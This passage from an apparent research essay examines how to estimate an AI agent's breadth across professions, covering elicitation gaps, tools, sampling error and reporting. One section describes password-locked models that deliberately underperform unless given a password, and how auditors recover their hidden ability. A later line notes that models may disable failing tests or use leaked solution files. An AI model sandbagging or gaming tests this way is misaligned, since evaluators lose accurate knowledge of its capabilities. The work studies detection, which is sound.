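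Chen and Arifuzzaman also tested a more general scaffold, which required Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for possible problems before starting but didn't tell it which ones to expect. The share of problems that the model pointed out rose from about 0.74 to 0.90, and its average task score rose by roughly 25%. Most of the benefit came from the planning step and more reliable delivery of the answer, and little came from having the model criticize and redo its work. The improvement is good evidence of an elicitation gap, because an instruction to look for problems contains no information about the data.

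The Skills in Li and colleagues' experiment contain much more information. They tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, and Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain varied by field:

| Field | Tasks | Without Skills | With Skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 points |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 points |
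| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 points |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 points |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 points |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 points |

With Skills, the gap between natural science and office work grows from less than 2 points to almost 18. Li and colleagues think the gains are largest where models saw little of the relevant procedures in training. If so, the Skills supplied knowledge that the models lacked.

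A further experiment fits this reading. Three of the agents scored 8 to 12 points lower when they wrote their own Skills before starting than when they had none. A model that already knew the procedures should have been able to write a useful guide. But this evidence is weak, because some agents never opened the guides they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task.

The comparison between fields is also uncertain. With 5 to 16 tasks in each, a few unusual tasks can change a field's gain considerably. *SoK* (2026), a review that discusses an earlier version of the suite, warns that differences between fields may come from how the tasks were built, how strict the tests are or how well the Skills are written. Li and colleagues did guard against the most obvious problem by rejecting Skills that contained expected outputs or commands copied from the solution.

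To check whether this sort of test works, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by *password-locking*, which means training a model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password, on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions.

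Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Training on one part of mathematics also restored performance in the others, in many cases even when each subject had a different password. When researchers had no good examples but could tell right answers from wrong ones, rewarding right answers often worked too. This failed when the locked model's visible performance was so poor that it rarely produced a right answer to reward.

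The method might work less well on abilities that are hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues added most of the locks by fine-tuning, which may make them easy to undo. In a small experiment with models that had the lock from the start of training, unlocking still succeeded but took two to four times as much data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether investigators could tell locked models from ordinary ones. Prompts were unreliable, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored full performance in every locked model. The same training sometimes improved the ordinary models too. The method is therefore good at bringing out an existing ability, but an improvement doesn't prove that the model was hiding one.

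A gap is one of elicitation if training reveals an ability the model already had, and one of competence if training has to create it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that improvement after further training isn't enough to tell the two apart. Training may make a model more reliable at something it could already do occasionally, or it may enable something that was out of reach. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions for separating teaching from elicitation. A simpler clue is the amount of training needed. One finished floor plan can show a model what the client expects, but it can hardly teach the model architecture. If the model's architecture score rises from 20% to 40% after that one example, most of the improvement is probably elicitation, whereas if the same improvement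 takes thousands of plans, the model has probably learned something new.

To compare professions, testers could train the model on the same number of demonstrations in accounting and architecture and plot the scores against that number. They should test both professions after each round, because architecture examples that also raise the accounting score may have corrected a general habit, such as submitting files without opening them. Running the same training on a model known to be weak at architecture would show how much improvement to expect without any hidden ability. The examples should come from the profession where the agent does badly, since Taylor and colleagues found that training a locked model on tasks where it already performed normally did not restore its performance on the others.

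As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, fine-tuning doesn't help estimate what a model would gain from tools or a better scaffold. An architect agent without a drawing program may still fail after fine-tuning on a thousand good demonstrations, and its failure would look just like a competence gap. Testers therefore need to provide adequate tools before they conclude anything from failed fine-tuning.

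## Estimating breadth from uneven evidence

Few testers have the resources to rerun the tests for every profession with better tools. Most claims about an agent's breadth are therefore based on scores with elicitation gaps of unknown and unequal size. Such scores can support at most a range of estimates, whose width depends partly on how the scores are combined.

### Three measures of breadth

Suppose a suite covers $n$ professions and the agent scores $S_i$ in profession $i$. An evaluator can report the average score $A$, the number of professions $N_t$ in which the agent reaches a threshold $t$, or the share of work $W_t$ in those professions, where profession $i$ has weight $w_i$:

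$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i S_i, \qquad N_t = \#\{i : S_i \ge t\}, \qquad W_t = \frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i \ge t} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weight can be the number of workers or their total pay. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) calculates total pay by multiplying each occupation's employment by its median salary. Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's occupations by total pay, but their headline result is an unweighted average across occupations.

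In an invented example, an agent has these scores, and the evaluator has estimated how large each elicitation gap could be:

| Profession | Measured score | Largest plausible gap | Highest plausible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 70% | 5 points | 75% |
| Accounting | 60% | 5 points | 65% |
| Law | 55% | 5 points | 60% |
| Journalism | 45% | 10 points | 55% |
| Mechanical engineering | 40% | 20 points | 60% |
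| Film editing | 20% | 30 points | 50% |

At a 50% threshold, the measured breadth is three professions. If every gap is as large as it could be, the true breadth is six, but the average rises only from 48% to 61%.

The count is more sensitive because it depends on which professions have the gaps. The gaps in the table add up to 75 points. If software development, accounting and law had 25 points each and the others had none, the breadth would still be three. If all six had 12.5 points, it would be five. The average would be 61% in every case, so it reflects the total loss from poor elicitation but not how unequal the losses are.

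The weighted share can be even more sensitive. If journalism, engineering and film editing employ 75% of the workers in the six professions, the share ranges from 25% to 100%. If they employ 10%, it ranges only from 90% to 100%. One large, badly equipped profession just below the threshold can therefore change the result more than several small ones.

Fields with little evidence can also receive large weights. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks they examined involve it. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3% of the tasks. Benchmarks are concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment.

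The range also depends on the threshold. In the example, it is five to six professions at 30%, two to four at 60%, and exactly one at 70%. Evaluators should choose the threshold before they see the scores, or report the range at several thresholds.

The upper figure of six is possible but not necessarily likely. If every gap were half as large as in the table, five professions would reach 50%. The gaps may also have a common cause. Suppose journalism, engineering and film editing each have an even chance of crossing the threshold with better tools. The chance that all three cross it is one in eight if their problems are unrelated, but it may be one in two if the problems all come from the same poor screen control.

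Six is not a strict upper limit in a larger suite either, because the plausible gaps are estimates, based for example on how much other models gained from better tools.

### When the lower bound fails

Three professions is a safe minimum only if none of the measured scores is too high. Leaked answers and lenient grading can both inflate scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds that models may disable failing tests or find solution files left in the test environment.

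If $F_i$ is the largest plausible overstatement in profession $i$ and $E_i$ the largest plausible elicitation gap, the breadth $B_t$ lies in the range

$$\#\{i : S_i - F_i \ge t\} \;\le\; B_t \;\le\; \#\{i : S_i + E_i \ge t\}.$$

If a lenient grader could have added 10 points to the law score, the range in the example becomes two to six. Lenient grading can also make the upper figure less plausible. If 10 of film editing's 20 points came from lenient grading, better tools would have to add 40 points, rather than 30, to bring it to the threshold.

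Protecting the lower bound can widen the elicitation gap. The International Network suggests disabling internet access where it isn't essential, but journalism and other research-heavy work depend on it. The network also recommends searching run records for copied answers, which avoids this problem.

### Sampling error by profession

So far the example has treated the measured scores as exact. If an agent passes a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For scores near 50%, this gives:

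| Source of the score | Tasks per profession | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, Full-Spectrum tier | About 1 | 50 points |
| GDPval, public set | 5 | 22 points |
| GDPval, full set | 30 | 9 points |
| APEX-Agents | 160 | 4 points |

These errors make it pointless to rank individual professions on the smaller sets, even if every agent has perfect tools. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task in all 44 GDPval occupations. With five tasks per occupation, we would expect it to pass all five in one or two occupations and fail all five in one or two others. A reader might look for reasons why the agent excels at one job and fails at another, even though its underlying pass rate is the same in both.

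Real differences between professions are also hard to detect with only a few tasks. If an agent's true success rates are 60% in accounting and 40% in journalism, a test with five tasks in each will show a higher score in accounting about 63% of the time, a tie 20% of the time, and a higher score in journalism 17% of the time. With one task in each, accounting scores higher only 36% of the time.

Sampling error can also inflate the count, in which case measured breadth is not a lower bound on true breadth. An agent with a true success rate of 40% in all 44 occupations has a breadth of zero at the 50% threshold. With five tasks per occupation, it would pass at least three tasks in about 14 occupations and so appear to meet the threshold there.

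Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each result, but this repetition doesn't solve the problem. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repetition mainly improves estimates of benchmark accuracy.

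Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half of all accounting tasks and a 5% chance on the rest. Nine independent attempts at each of five tasks would measure its success on those five with a standard error of about 3 points. The standard error for its success in accounting generally would be about 20 points, compared with 22 for a single attempt at each task. A claim about breadth concerns accounting generally, so the larger error is the relevant one. The true error may be larger still, because test tasks are not a random sample of an accountant's work.

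Small samples are more useful when combined. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 22.7% of the 55 Full-Spectrum tasks, with a standard error of about 6 points. That is a reasonable estimate of its average across the subfields, but the individual results are weak evidence of which subfields it is good at. An evaluator could also divide occupations into two large groups before testing, such as those that mostly use text and those that mostly use graphical software. With 100 tasks in each group, the difference between their pass rates would have a standard error of about 7 points.

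NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which analyze all the results together to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. Applied to professions, this analysis would pull an extreme score based on five tasks toward the overall average, but it would not remove the effect of unequal tools. When NIST applied the method to 22 AI models on a science test, chemistry questions were harder for them than physics or biology questions. A low estimate for film editing could similarly come from hard tasks or from missing software, and testers could not tell which from the analysis unless they had varied the software.

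More tasks would make the estimates more precise, but they would also cost more to run. Agents' Last Exam has 1,017 verified private tasks in addition to its public ones, for a total of about 21 per subfield. Sun and colleagues put the average cost of running a frontier agent at $3 to $10 per task, so running every task once might cost between $3,500 and $12,000. The standard error for a typical subfield would still be about 11 points, and the true error is larger because some tasks are variations on the same piece of work.

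### What different users need

A risk assessor needs to know the best performance someone could plausibly get from the model, since people who misuse it may have better tools than the testers. The upper end of the range therefore matters most, so film editing in the example should count as a possible skill even though the agent scored 20%.

Repeated attempts matter for the same reason. If an agent has a 40% chance of completing an engineering task, and its attempts are independent, it has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 6% chance of succeeding every time. Someone who can recognize a good result and discard the others may care about the 78%, but a client who will use whatever comes back cares about the 40%. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to choose a scoring method that suits their purpose, such as average accuracy for typical performance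 and worst-case statistics for risk. If the skill being tested is dangerous, the worst case is the one in which the agent performs best.

An employer needs to know how a product it can buy scores on the work its own staff do, so a count across 44 occupations is of little use to a company that employs people in only three of them. To test an agent in their own setting, employers could adapt TEVV-Athlon, which NIST (2026) introduced in August as a framework for assessing the real-world impact of AI systems.

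The right threshold for an employer may also be well below 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues analyze an arrangement in which a professional tries the AI model, reviews the result, and does the work personally if it isn't good enough. Suppose the work takes a person $T$ hours, reviewing the agent's attempt takes $R$ hours, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. Ignoring the agent's fee, one attempt saves time on average if

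$$R + (1-p)T < T, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{R}{T}.$$

For a four-hour task with a one-hour review, the agent only has to succeed more than 25% of the time. At that threshold, the range in the example is five to six professions, so uncertainty about tools matters much less. But the calculation holds only if the reviewer catches every serious mistake, which is a strong assumption in law or engineering.

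Consistency matters too. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on draft NIST guidance, argue that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. If two agents both average 50% on a company's accounting tasks, one that always succeeds on half of the tasks is more useful than one that succeeds half the time on every task, because the company can learn which tasks to delegate.

### When tools improve faster than models

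When an agent lacks good tools for some professions, the model looks narrower than it is, and the trend in its breadth over time can also be distorted. Suppose testers give the agent in the example better research, engineering and editing tools a year later, and its scores rise to their highest plausible values. A chart would show breadth doubling from three professions to six, even though the model had not changed.

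The agent has become broader, since customers can now use it for more kinds of work, but the doubling is not evidence that the model has become more general. If each new profession requires months of work on special tools, progress will depend on how many people build them. A more general model should also improve in professions for which nobody has built anything new.

Evaluators can estimate how much of a score gain came from the model and how much from the tools by separating professions whose tools changed from those whose tools stayed the same. If scores rise by 25 points in the first group and 5 in the second, then roughly 5 points of the first group's gain came from the model and 20 from the tools. This assumes that a better model would have helped both groups equally. Running the old model with the new tools is a better check.

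Poor tools can also hide progress. A model's potential in film editing might rise from 50% to 80% over two years while its score stays near 20%, because the agent still can't operate the editing program. When somebody fixes the program's interface, the score could jump by 60 points at once, far above what forecasters would have predicted from the earlier scores.

Sun and colleagues plan to occasionally move private tasks into the public set and retire old ones, which reduces leaks. But these changes would make breadth harder to compare across years, unless testers kept some tasks in common or ran old and new models on the same new tasks.

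### What to report for each profession

Two existing proposals cover much of what readers need to judge breadth, although neither is designed for comparing professions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold behind each benchmark result. The International Network's guidance is for third-party evaluators who run automatically graded tests. It leaves out agent evaluations, tests of professional-level work that require specialist knowledge, and the interpretation of results. It notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to the NIST draft and other documents for more on them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) explains that the draft covers both language models and agent systems, but only in automated benchmark tests.

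Readers need to know what tools and scaffold agents had in each profession to judge whether film editing had worse equipment than accounting. The Harness Card includes the tool list, network access, time and step limits, how context is handled, and the rules for retrying and stopping. Testers could publish one card for the suite and add the differences for each profession, including file converters and reference sources. They should also report how often agents used each profession's main program, because agents may not use a program that is installed.

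A score of 60% means less if the suite left out most of the job. The International Network asks evaluators to define the scope of a test and acknowledge what it excludes, but the Harness Card has no field for this. To compare professions, evaluators also need a count of the tasks rejected in each one.

**Elicitation effort.** If testers spent three weeks improving the setup for software development and an afternoon on law, the law score should have a wider range. The International Network asks evaluators to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, including settings they later discarded. This record makes it harder to try many scaffolds and publish only the most flattering one, though Zhang, Xu and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not solve this problem. Testers should also record the time spent on each profession and the score after each change, so readers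 can see whether the score was still rising when testers stopped.

As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to tune the setup and reserving the other 20–30% for the final score. With GDPval's five public tasks per occupation, that would leave about one task for the score. Even 30 tasks would leave only six to nine, so a score near 50% would have a standard error of 17 to 20 percentage points. Developers of suites that cover many professions would do better to write separate tasks for tuning.

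Testing a model on the same tasks with free tools and with licensed tools gives a direct estimate of part of the elicitation gap. Outsiders can repeat the test with free tools, while the result with licensed tools is probably closer to what the model can do. A license-free track can't provide this estimate if it drops the tasks that need paid software. Neither proposal requires this comparison. The closest is a recommendation by Zhang, Xu and colleagues to run at least two models in two scaffolds each. Testers could use the same design with two sets of tools and report the results by profession.

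The International Network asks for standard errors or confidence intervals, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues ask for the variation between scaffolds and the number of times the models' ranking reverses. Neither asks for a plausible upper limit on the gains from better tools and scaffolds. Evaluators should report that limit separately from sampling error, because testing more tasks reduces only the sampling error.

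In the six-profession example, an evaluator might report that the agent reached 50% in three professions and could reach it in up to six with adequate tools. If each score came from 30 tasks, the evaluator should add that only software development is clearly above the threshold. Accounting, at 60%, and law, at 55%, would each need more tasks before the evaluator could count them with confidence. Law would need roughly 270 tasks in total, even at a fairly lenient one-sided confidence level of 95%.
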